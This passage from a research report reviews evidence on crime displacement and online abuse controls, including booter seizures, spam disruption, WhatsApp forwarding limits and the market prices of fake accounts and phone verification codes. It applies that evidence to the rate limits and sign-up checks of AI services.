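| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
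| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%, so displacement was still absent from more than two-thirds of them. The difference matters for AI services because an abuser who buys more accounts is changing method, but only 49 observations looked at changes of method.

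Counting observations also does not measure the amount of displacement, so a slight shift adds as much to the 26% as a complete relocation. Guerette and Bowers had enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient for 13 of the evaluations. When crime did move to nearby places, the amount was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area. Older reviews had reached similar conclusions with simpler methods. In 1993, John Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies, and 40% of the 55 studies in Hesseling's review reported none.

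The Center explains in its notes on the data that two reviewers recorded displacement whenever the evidence was "consistent with" it, and that many of the original evaluations were too weakly designed to show whether it had occurred. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough guide to how often displacement is found when evaluators look for it.

Two of the Center's examples are closer to online friction than the averages are. New identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved to likely alternative crimes. After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes there fell without any visible increase in bank robbery or other robberies. In both cases the measure covered nearly every provider of the service. Assuming all Swedish banks applied the new rules alike, a fraudster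 could not switch to a bank that still used the old ones.

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed trials of extra police attention at small places with a lot of crime. They found 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, containing 78 separate tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in the randomised studies, which are more trustworthy. Where researchers measured spillovers, nearby areas improved slightly on average.

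Some cases differ from the average. In St. Louis, police targeted three drug locations, and at one of them trouble moved to surrounding addresses. Many researchers did not look for displacement, including those who ran the best-known experiment in the field, which randomly assigned 110 hot spots in Minneapolis to extra patrols or ordinary policing. Others checked only a narrow strip. An experiment with monitored cameras in Newark looked for spillovers within 291 feet of the area each camera could see.

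### The Bogotá trial

The strongest evidence against the reassuring average comes from Bogotá, Colombia, where in 2016 the city worked with researchers to test policing on a scale nobody had tried before. The trial, reported in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, extra municipal services, both or neither.

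Scale matters because, as Ken Pease warned, displaced crime can scatter too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose doubled patrols prevent five crimes on each of 750 streets, and each street has ten neighbouring streets of its own. An average of half a crime more on each neighbouring street would cancel the gain.

Many untreated streets lie next to treated ones, which also biases the comparison. Thefts that move to those streets make the patrols look more effective than they are, so Blattman and colleagues had to estimate spillovers as well as direct effects.

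Blattman and colleagues found that more intense patrols and services modestly deterred crime where they occurred, but in most cases the crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. Property crimes seemed to move most easily, while violent crimes may not have moved. In a 2019 working version of the paper, the confidence intervals ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3% from the two policies together, though there was suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicide and rape across the city.

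None of these estimates is precise. The direct effects were so small that it is hard to tell from the trial whether crime fell slightly overall or not at all. Murders and rapes are also rare compared with thefts, so chance alone can shift their totals by several percent, and the published version makes no firm claim about violence. Still, this randomised trial of nearly two thousand streets found displacement where the reviews would have predicted mild diffusion. Braga and colleagues include it among their 78 tests and cite it as a recent case of modest displacement. The difference may come from the setting, since 51 of their 65 studies took place in the United States, or it may arise because many of the smaller studies could not have detected thinly spread spillovers.

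Blattman and colleagues suggest that offenders with a sustained motive are more likely to move elsewhere than those who act in passion. Someone who steals phones for a living still needs money after a patrol arrives, but a fight that an officer prevents may not happen later or somewhere else. Most of the misuse that AI companies try to limit by capping requests looks more like phone theft, because sending 10,000 scam messages takes a sustained motive.

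### Protection built into cars

Offenders can wait for a police patrol to leave, but car makers can build protection into the car itself. Two natural experiments show how thieves responded.

In Mexico, Ford installed Lojack, the radio tracker that Ayres and Levitt had studied in American cities, in some of its new models in some states. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the theft risk of the protected cars fell by 48%. But thefts of the same models rose in states where Ford had not introduced the tracker, which offset 18% of the reduction. The net reduction was about 39% of the thefts that would otherwise have happened among the protected cars.

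The thefts presumably moved hundreds of kilometres in some cases but stayed with the same car models, so somebody seems to have wanted those models in particular. The total is the same whether the original thieves travelled or gangs in the other states met the demand. An abuser looking for a substitute AI service is in a similar position, except that an equivalent service is a few clicks away.

American car owners without Lojack had benefited from it because thieves could not tell which cars had it. In Mexico, however, the list of protected models was public. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the device harms other owners when thieves can identify protected cars. Even so, more than four-fifths of the deterred thefts were not replaced by thefts of unprotected models elsewhere.

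From 1998 the European Union required an engine immobiliser in all new cars. This is a simple, cheap electronic lock that keeps the engine from starting without the right key. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule to avoid a common problem in research on security devices: the people who buy them often live where theft is worst. Under the rule, whether a car had an immobiliser depended on its year of manufacture rather than on how worried its owner was about theft.

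Using data on individual car models in the Netherlands, van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the immobiliser cut the probability of car theft by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008. This is the net effect across the whole fleet, after subtracting the thefts that moved to cars without an immobiliser, mainly older ones.

This kind of displacement was temporary because owners eventually scrapped the older cars. By 2008 a car from before the rule was at least ten years old and worth much less to a thief. A requirement on all new AI models might produce a similar benefit for a while, but downloaded models do not wear out, and developers who ignore the requirement could keep releasing better ones. The Dutch result also depends on a regulator that could reach every manufacturer selling into the market, and no AI company acting alone has that power over other developers.

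### British gas

Some of the most striking evidence on small obstacles concerns suicide, which criminologists have studied to learn whether people switch to another method when one becomes harder to use. Until the 1960s, British homes burned coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide. Suppliers then changed to gas that was almost free of it. They did this for commercial reasons, not to prevent suicide, so the change is a natural experiment.

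Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, showed that suicides by domestic gas fell in every age group and in both sexes between 1960 and 1971, in step with the fall in the gas's carbon monoxide content. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, reported that total suicides in England and Wales also fell by about 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Gas accounted for a little over 40% of the 1963 suicides and almost none by 1975. Most of the fall in gas suicides was therefore not offset by a rise in other methods, even though those methods remained available.

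Scotland and the Netherlands also removed carbon monoxide from their gas, but total suicides there showed no comparable fall. In a follow-up, *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) concluded that suicides by other methods were rising there at the same time for unrelated reasons, which hid the benefit. This explanation is plausible, but a sceptic could read the same increase as displacement. Telling the two apart would require knowing how suicides by other methods would have changed without the new gas, and no comparison country can show that with certainty.

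Suppliers changed the gas in every home they served, and people in a suicidal crisis often get through it if the means are not immediately at hand. This is much closer to misuse on impulse than to a fraud business with a weekly target. For example, a customer who is furious with a restaurant might think of asking an AI agent to post fifty bad reviews, but may well give up if the first service asks for a phone number. Burglars sometimes give up too. In interviews that Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity after being thwarted, and some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

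### From streets to software

The difficulty of learning a new area was much of what kept offenders from moving in these studies. Criminologists call this pattern familiarity decay. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement becomes less likely with distance because unfamiliar areas take effort to learn and carry more risk. Even determined offenders need time to scout new territory, which reduces crime for a while.

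A dealer who left the Jersey City site had to find new customers and perhaps fight someone for a new corner. Software removes most of these obstacles. Many AI companies accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can often move a script from one service to another by changing an address, a key and the name of the model. A spammer who reaches a cap can switch to a rival service within an hour without competing with other spammers for a place there, much as a customer of an attack-for-hire website can look for another seller the same night. The low rates of movement in Jersey City, roughly one in ten, are therefore a poor guide to how many professional abusers would change AI services.

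Some obstacles to moving between services remain online. A new service may reject the payment card or hold a new customer to low limits, and prompts that worked on one model may fail on another. These obstacles delay an experienced operation by an afternoon. They could stop a person with only a passing interest, and the offline studies suggest that such people are common. When London police closed streets and cracked down on a prostitution market, researchers found little evidence that the women had gone elsewhere, and many turned out to have had no strong commitment to the trade. The Center expects career criminals to look for new opportunities and casual ones to give up. Rate limits rarely affect casual abusers, who seldom send enough requests to reach them. Sign-up checks and fees do affect casual abusers, so the offline evidence supports that kind of friction more than caps on volume.

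Almost half of the observations in Guerette and Bowers's review concerned movement between places, and researchers usually checked only the areas next to the protected one. This is defensible offline, since most offenders stay close to home. But the Center concedes that some may move to other jurisdictions or take up crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. If so, some of the crime that seemed to disappear from the streets may have moved online, where none of these studies would have found it.

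## Natural experiments online: spam, message limits and attacks for hire

Some kinds of online misuse are easier to count than burglaries. Spam filters log the messages they stop, and researchers can run decoy servers that record attacks. Companies and police have also restricted or cut off services on known dates, often for the whole world at once.

Researchers usually study such changes with an interrupted time series. They model the trend before the change, including regular swings such as those around school holidays, and test whether later counts depart from that trend by more than chance would explain. When a change applies worldwide, there is no unaffected group for comparison, so the effects of other events in the same few weeks can be mistaken for those of the change.

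### Spam: servers, addresses and banks

In 2008 most spam came from botnets, large networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Several of the biggest were run from servers at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. On 11 November the two main carriers that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, after the reporter Brian Krebs sent them evidence that security researchers had collected. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight, though filtering companies' estimates ranged from around half to three-quarters.

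By late March 2009, 19 weeks after McColo was disconnected, Google's filtering service Postini was counting about as much spam as before. If the volume recovered steadily over that period, the disconnection prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam. The infected computers had only lost contact with their controllers. A few days after the disconnection, McColo briefly found another carrier, and the operators of a botnet called Rustock used it to redirect their infected machines to new servers in Russia. Other botnets grew to replace those that did not recover.

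Spammers also need web addresses for their shops. Until late 2009 many used addresses ending in .cn, which were cheap and easy to register. That December the Chinese registry began to require paperwork from applicants, including a business licence and proof of identity. This is a clear case of friction, because anyone willing to go through the process could still buy an address. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) compared registration records with collections of spam and found that spammers largely stopped registering .cn addresses and turned to Russia's .ru instead.

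The Chinese registry had got rid of its spammers, but the recipients of the spam gained little, since a link to a .ru shop works as well as a link to a .cn shop. Liu and colleagues also examined an agreement from late 2010 under which eNom, a large American seller of web addresses, took down the addresses of illegal pharmacies. Here too, spammers could buy from a competitor. The study tracked where spammers moved their addresses, not how much spam they sent, so it can't show whether the trouble of moving made any of them give up.

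In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that was hardest to replace. They followed the links in three months of spam to the shops behind them, which sold medicines, replica watches and pirated software. Then they placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A spammer can buy a new web address in minutes, but few banks will process card payments for a fake pharmacy, and arranging an account with one can take weeks.

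Makers of the genuine products soon tested this idea. They bought from the shops, identified the bank and complained to Visa or MasterCard, which pressed the bank to close the seller's account. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked these sellers' banking relationships over two years. Sellers who faced persistent complaints lost accounts faster than they could replace them, and some closed or stopped taking Visa. Others found new banks and tried to keep out test buyers by checking customers more closely, which also put off some real customers.

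McCoy and colleagues measured the effect on sellers, not on spam. Worldwide spam fell in those years, but a large pharmacy scheme had closed in the autumn of 2010 and Microsoft disabled Rustock in March 2011, so the fall can't all be attributed to the banks. Both the banks and the Chinese registry left spammers free to continue, but the registry restricted domain names, which dozens of competitors also sold, while the banks cut off card processing, which almost nobody else would sell to them. Rival AI services are more like the registries, as long as several of them offer similar models on similar terms.

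### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Of the cases in this section, WhatsApp's limits on forwarding are the most like a rate limit on an AI service. Users could still send whatever they liked, but spreading a message widely took more effort.

The limits followed a series of mob killings in India in 2018, after rumours about child kidnappers had spread through the app. Users had been able to forward a message to about 250 chats at once. In July 2018 the company cut this to 20, and to five in India, and in January 2019 it applied the limit of five everywhere. A chat could be a group of up to 256 people, so forwarding a message once could still reach 1,275 others, and the sender could then forward it to five more groups.

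In April 2020 WhatsApp went further and let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. Later that month it said the number of these "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%.

The 70% drop is large for such a small obstacle, but it is WhatsApp's own figure, and the company did not publish its method. WhatsApp cannot read the messages, so the figure covers jokes and prayers as well as dangerous rumours. Copying the text into a new message also restarts the forwarding count, so a message can keep spreading this way without showing up in the figure. The period was also unusual, since much of the world had just gone into lockdown.

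Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) had already simulated the limit of five in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* Their epidemiological model, in which people who receive a message may become "infected" and pass it on, used data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulations, the limit considerably delayed the spread of messages but did not stop the ones people were very keen to share.

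The same forwarding limit can stop a weak rumour but only delay a strong one. Suppose each chat contains ten people who have not seen the message, and 1% of readers forward it to as many chats as they can. With a limit of 20 chats, each person who forwards the message leads to two more who do, so it keeps spreading. With a limit of five, that number drops to 0.5 and the message dies out. If 10% of readers forward it, each forwarder leads to 20 more under the first limit and five more under the second, so the lower limit slows the message without stopping it. Only a limit of one chat, which brings the number down to one, comes close to containing it.

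Nobody seems to have measured whether the rumours moved to other apps. WhatsApp counted only its own messages and the simulation included only one app, so neither could detect a group that took its rumours to Telegram. There is some evidence that senders changed their methods. During the 2019 Indian election, Reuters reported that digital marketers and political activists were getting round WhatsApp's restrictions with unofficial copies of the app and cheap bulk-messaging software. People who forwarded rumours to friends without much thought probably didn't go to that trouble.

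### Attacks for hire

The best measurements of displacement online come from the market in distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. People without the skill to launch an attack can pay a website known as a booter or stresser, which charges a few dollars a month for a basic plan and around $20 for unlimited use. Many customers are young and use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams at their schools.

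When police seize a booter, they take over its web address and show its customers a warning page. Because this removes the service rather than just slowing its users, seizures are better evidence about whether users switch to other services than about the effects of friction. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be closing an account or withdrawing a model, not cutting the weekly allowance.

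In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses, and two research groups measured the results in different ways. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers. Booters often forge the victim's address on small requests to badly configured servers, which then send much larger replies to the victim. A decoy poses as one of these servers and records each attack without passing it on.

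With five years of such records, they estimated that attacks fell 32% below the expected trend for ten weeks. Attacks on the United States fell by 49% and those on Britain by 27%, but attacks on France did not change significantly, possibly because French speakers had their own booters. The seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed services came back under a similar name.

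Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Requests to the servers that amplify attacks fell steeply after the website seizures. For one type of server, traffic at the exchange in the 30 days after the seizures was less than a quarter of its level in the 30 days before. But they found no significant fall in the traffic that hit victims or in the number of systems under attack. They concluded that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the amplifying servers were still available for others to use.

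The two groups counted slightly different things. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if it received heavy traffic from more than ten servers by one particular technique. They also compared a few weeks on either side of 19 December without adjusting for the season. Collier and colleagues did adjust for it, and suggest that this is why Kopp's group found a smaller effect. That would make sense if attacks normally rise over Christmas, as police assumed when they chose the date, but later data showed that attacks sometimes fall then.

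Kopp and colleagues also had accounts with several booters, because they had paid for attacks on their own equipment. One seized booter was attracting visitors at a new address within three days, and the researchers' old login still worked there, so its customers needed to do little more than find the new address.

Closing a single service had brought a smaller fall in attacks. When police took down Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, in April 2018, attacks dropped by about a fifth for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, presumably in revenge. Guerette would call this malign displacement.

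### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with the British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters. About half the booters then in operation went offline. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost an address in December and returned.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, a study led from Cambridge University, measured what followed. Some of the researchers had helped the police to monitor and rank the booters, and they hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites. This let them record every visit, about 20 million requests in all. They combined these logs with four other kinds of evidence:

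- estimates from the analytics company Similarweb of visits to 94 booter addresses before and after the seizures
- more than 47 million records of attacks from two networks of decoy servers and from Netscout, a company that protects customers against them
- the running totals of attacks that booters display to attract customers, which the researchers collected from 207 sites every Monday
- about 1,700 forum posts and 34,000 messages in the booters' own channels on Telegram, a messaging app

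Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. Most returned under nearly the same domain name with a different ending. All 11 seized in May came back, half of them within 42 hours. By then operators typically took two hours to set up a newly bought address, down from eight. Most of the 23 December booters that never returned disappeared without explanation, though two of their operators advertised their web address and source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work.

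The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but after two weeks the new addresses were getting only about 5,000 between them. Vu and colleagues put the fall at 80–90%, though it is nearer 80% on these rounded figures. The earlier total also includes the 23 booters that did not return, so the comparison overstates the loss for those that did. If the returning sites had received half of the earlier visits, they lost a little over half of their traffic.

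Attacks also fell, but by less and only briefly. The table shows the four counts for the weeks after the December seizures. The percentages are converted from coefficients in the published models, which compare each count with its expected level. The last column applies the same calculation to Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures. Most attacks associated with booters exploit UDP, a simple internet protocol that lets senders easily forge their address.

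| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall against expected level | Fall at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers (Hopscotch) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% | 37% |
| Decoy servers (AmpPot) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% | Not significant |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% | 18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% | Not significant |

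Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20–40%. It lasted at most about six weeks, after which one of the decoy networks recorded more attacks than before. Attacks using TCP, a protocol less typical of booters, did not fall significantly. The May seizures had no clear effect on any of the four counts.

In two of the four sources, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021 without any seizures as they did in 2022 with them. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect. They still think the seizures had some effect, because attacks fell in all four sources in 2022 but in only two in 2021, and because Netscout's count of UDP attacks reached its lowest level just after the seizures.

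Even at face value, a 30% drop in attacks for six weeks is about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Collier and colleagues' estimate for the 2018 operation works out to about 6%. But Vu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later estimated that attacks recovered from that operation in about six weeks too.

### Why the sites came back and the visitors did not

An operator could return with only a copy of the site and a new address, but customers had to find out that the site had moved. Operators announced new addresses on Telegram, which helped only the customers who followed them there. A popular website that listed working booters shut down after the December seizures, and searches for booters increasingly led to news reports about police action. About three-quarters of the 653,107 internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried only one of them, so most customers may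 not have known of a second booter.

Customers who found the new site often had to register again, because operators had erased their records for safety. Registering took little effort, but customers had to do it just after a police warning, and they were not hardened criminals. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

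Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. These attracted 7,001 visits in two months, and on their busiest day they had about a third as many visits as all the seized and returned sites together. In March 2023 the agency announced that it had been running them. From then on, customers had to consider that any unfamiliar booter might belong to the police, so, as with the hidden transmitters in American cars, they could not avoid the risk by choosing a different seller.

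When a service came back under a new address, the seizure of its old one therefore acted as friction. The delay and doubt seem to have been enough to deter most casual customers, which is consistent with the cases of the British gas supply and the thwarted burglars.

The recovery in attacks is harder to explain, since visits did not recover. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over some of the business, or that users turned to other services and kinds of attack. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures. Unlike in 2018, they did not absorb the lost customers, and the recovery came from various smaller newcomers.

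Visits are also a poor measure of attacks, since a subscription allows unlimited use. Suppose, hypothetically, that a booter has 1,000 customers, of whom 100 launch 50 attacks a week and 900 launch one. If all 900 occasional customers leave, the booter loses 90% of its customers but only 15% of its attacks. Vu and colleagues describe a smaller, more committed group of users after December, who came back within two weeks of the May seizures.

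This complicates calculating a displacement quotient, because the result depends on what counts as B, the place misuse might move to. If B is the returned sites, at most about a quarter of the visits moved there, and the operation looks like a success. If B is the whole market, attacks were back at their old level within six weeks. An AI company that closes an abuser's accounts and watches for that abuser to return is measuring something like the returned sites.

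The study also provides limited evidence about resellers. Some booters have no attack equipment and pass their customers' orders to larger booters through an API, much as a reseller proxy passes requests to an AI model. In the week after the December seizures, the number of users sending such orders to the seized booters fell from more than 1,200 a day to about 100. A few did not notice the seizures, including one user, probably a reseller, whose software kept ordering three-hour attacks on the same few targets from a defunct booter, at up to 500 requests a day.

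Cutting off a large supplier can disrupt many small sellers at once. Collier and colleagues suspected this had happened when several smaller booters disappeared after Webstresser closed. An AI provider that bans the accounts behind a reseller proxy may likewise cut off many users it has never seen, though those users would only need to find another reseller.

### Payments, shop windows and warnings

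Some measures were closer to friction than seizures were, because they left booters running but made them harder to pay for, find or use with a clear conscience.

PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and customers of a large one called vDOS could then pay only in Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite an analysis of the site's leaked records, which found that only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The site was still running at the same address, so the inconvenience of changing payment method was enough to drive away the rest. vDOS probably remained profitable. Nobody tracked the customers who left, and some may have gone to a booter that still accepted PayPal, so the figure measures how much friction a service's customers will tolerate, not how much misuse the friction prevents.

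In October 2016 HackForums, a large forum for amateur hackers, closed the section where booters advertised. Attacks fell 30% below trend for 13 weeks, the longest effect that Collier and colleagues found. Buyers could still use every booter that had advertised there, but had lost the place where they compared them. A replacement forum later attracted almost 800 members and then closed in April 2018, and its imitators never caught on. Israeli police had arrested the men who ran vDOS seven weeks before HackForums closed the section, which may have caused part of the fall.

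The British warnings cost much less, a few thousand pounds in all. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts that appeared when someone in Britain searched for booters. The adverts told young people that booter attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, scaling both to 100 in June 2016. In 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the advertising campaign the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. Attacks kept rising in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland until April 2018, when police closed Webstresser. British numbers stayed flat for about two months after the adverts stopped, then jumped and began growing again.

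The study counted attacks by the victim's country, while the adverts were targeted by the searcher's country. This relies on the assumption that attackers mostly choose victims in their own country, which seems reasonable for gamers but is not certain. If British customers had switched to American targets, the American figures would hardly show it, because Britain had only about 16% as many attacks as the US. But an advert that discourages people from using booters gives them no reason to choose a foreign victim, so this displacement seems unlikely.

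The adverts were not randomly assigned, and one country's flat line could have another cause. Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term effects. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts deterred newcomers, many of whom believed that booters were legal, but not existing users. A warning on the sign-up page of an AI service might deter the same sort of newcomer. It probably wouldn't do much to deter a professional fraudster, who already knows that fraud is illegal.

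### The 2026 operations

Police have since combined these methods on a larger scale. In April 2026 forces from 21 countries took down 53 web addresses, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people identified as users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). American investigators seized services linked to eight of the addresses. Two of the services, Vac Stresser and Mythical Stress, each advertised tens of thousands of attacks a day. The investigators and Dutch police also launched search adverts much like the British ones, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*.

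In September the department seized the addresses of NightmareStresser, which called itself the longest-running service of its kind. It had more than 550,000 users and offered attacks for €25 to €19,999, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of either operation's effect on attacks. The official announcements give the numbers of addresses, arrests and warnings. The department had already seized one of NightmareStresser's addresses in 2022, but the court papers for the second seizure attribute hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks to the service since that year, according to Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026).

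## What it costs to buy a way round a limit

Most of what gets a user past a limit is for sale at advertised prices, including ready-made accounts, solved CAPTCHAs and phone codes. Sellers have to cover their costs, so these prices are evidence of how well limits work. If a company makes accounts harder to create, each one takes more labour or equipment and the price should rise. If the price stays at a few cents, the company's checks are probably not stopping many determined buyers.

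A price is hard to interpret without knowing what the buyer earns, and it can change for reasons unrelated to limits. It may rise because more people want accounts, or fall because buyers have found something better. It also reflects only people who know where to buy a way round the limit, and leaves out anyone who gives up when a website asks for a phone number.

### Spam earnings and CAPTCHAs

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what spam earned. They took over part of a botnet's traffic and pointed the links in its emails at a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy, which recorded how many people tried to buy. Almost 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million emails.

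Two years later, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that a CAPTCHA should be judged the same way, by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what it protects. By then, solutions from low-paid workers sold for around $1 per thousand. If an email service required a CAPTCHA for every message, a spammer would pay $1,000 to send a million emails that earn $8. If it required one only at sign-up, and each account lasted for 10,000 emails, the same million would cost 10 cents. The deterrent therefore depends on how often the service requires a check, and phone and card checks on AI accounts usually come only at sign-up.

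### Twitter before and after a mass shutdown

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked the market for fake Twitter accounts with the company's permission. Between June 2012 and April 2013 they bought about 121,000 accounts from 27 sellers, at a median price of 4 cents each. Prices hardly changed, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day. The researchers attributed this to the sellers being under little pressure.

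Some checks affected the price. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, 56% more than the 3 cents for accounts without one. Sellers asked 10 cents for a Facebook account without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with it.

When Twitter demanded a CAPTCHA, 92% of the sellers' sign-up attempts failed. CAPTCHAs affected the sellers' prices much less than that figure suggests, because attempts cost so little that the sellers just made more. An AI company that reports how many sign-ups it has blocked may be counting repeated attempts by the same few sellers.

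Thomas and colleagues then used naming patterns in the accounts they had bought to find several million others from the same sellers. Twitter disabled an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, and the researchers immediately placed 16 new orders. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended, and one seller told them that all of its stock had been suspended.

Advertised prices did not rise appreciably, but the cost of a working account rose. When accounts sold for 4 cents each and only one in ten worked, a buyer would pay 40 cents per working account. Two weeks later, 54% of newly bought accounts arrived suspended, so a working one cost about 9 cents. Sellers who honoured their promise to replace dead accounts would have reduced that cost further. The shutdown destroyed the sellers' stock, but they could still make more. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption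 would require Twitter to make registration more expensive and catch fake accounts at sign-up.

The sellers earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 in a year from all these accounts, while Thomas and colleagues estimated that sending spam or selling fake antivirus software brought in tens of millions. Accounts therefore seem to have been a small expense for the people who used them, and even doubling the price permanently might not have put many of those people out of business.

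### Phone numbers as a barrier

Phone checks are supposed to be a stronger barrier because every number costs money. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (2014), Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked 14 sellers of phone-verified Google accounts, whose prices ranged from 8.5 to 50 cents an account. All 2,217 accounts in their first round of purchases worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month, so a buyer had to keep paying for replacements.

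During the study the price fell by 30–40%. The published abstract links the fall to sellers' bulk use of free internet phone numbers and to short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. In January Google blocked the easiest of these numbers to get, and limited other internet phone services and some Indian and Indonesian carriers to one account per number. The price then returned to its earlier level.

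This is the clearest case of a defence changing a price. The price only returned to its earlier level, though, so Google had closed a gap without making phone checks stronger than before. The researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April. Only 12% used the carrier behind 80% of the earlier purchases, but some used internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before. The effect lasted at least about three months, but the researchers stopped measuring soon after the April purchase, so the study doesn't show how much longer it continued.

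*Identity Amortization* (2026) reworks the 2014 figures to show that prices per account can also overstate what a large operation pays. A phone code bought as a service cost 14 cents and verified one account. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents but could verify several, and 58% of the abusive accounts belonged to groups of five or more that shared a number. Spread over five accounts, the SIM card costs 2.8 to 8.4 cents per account. Someone who wants a single account therefore pays up to five times as much as an account farm pays per account.

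A cap on accounts per number removes this advantage. If each number can verify only three accounts, the 42-cent SIM card costs 14 cents per account, the same as a code. Google currently applies such a cap, according to its help page *Verify your account*, which advises people who reach the cap to use a friend's or relative's number. An account farm that reaches it has to buy another SIM card.

### Phone codes today

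The best current price series is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what sellers charge for a phone verification code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the index in *Science* and covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms and puts the typical price at around 50 cents.

The price of a verification code varies widely between countries. In the year to July 2025 a code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. Japan and Britain differ in many other ways, but a code costs about 50 times as much in Japan,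 which suggests that rules on buying a SIM card can raise the price more than any check a single website adds at sign-up.

Most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number, so buyers normally choose whichever country is cheapest. But WhatsApp and Telegram show the user's phone number, which makes a foreign account easier to spot. Codes for these two apps cost $1.02 and 89 cents on average, compared with about 8 cents for Meta and 12 cents for Amazon.

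Codes for WhatsApp and Telegram also became 15% and 12% more expensive in the month before a national election, across the 61 elections studied. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They think the increases came from people who needed local accounts to influence voters. If so, prices rose without any change in the apps' checks, and an analyst who looked only at prices might have credited them with better security.

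The codes vary in quality, as the Twitter accounts did. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If failed codes aren't refunded, a buyer pays for almost five of the first seller's codes, on average, to get one working account.

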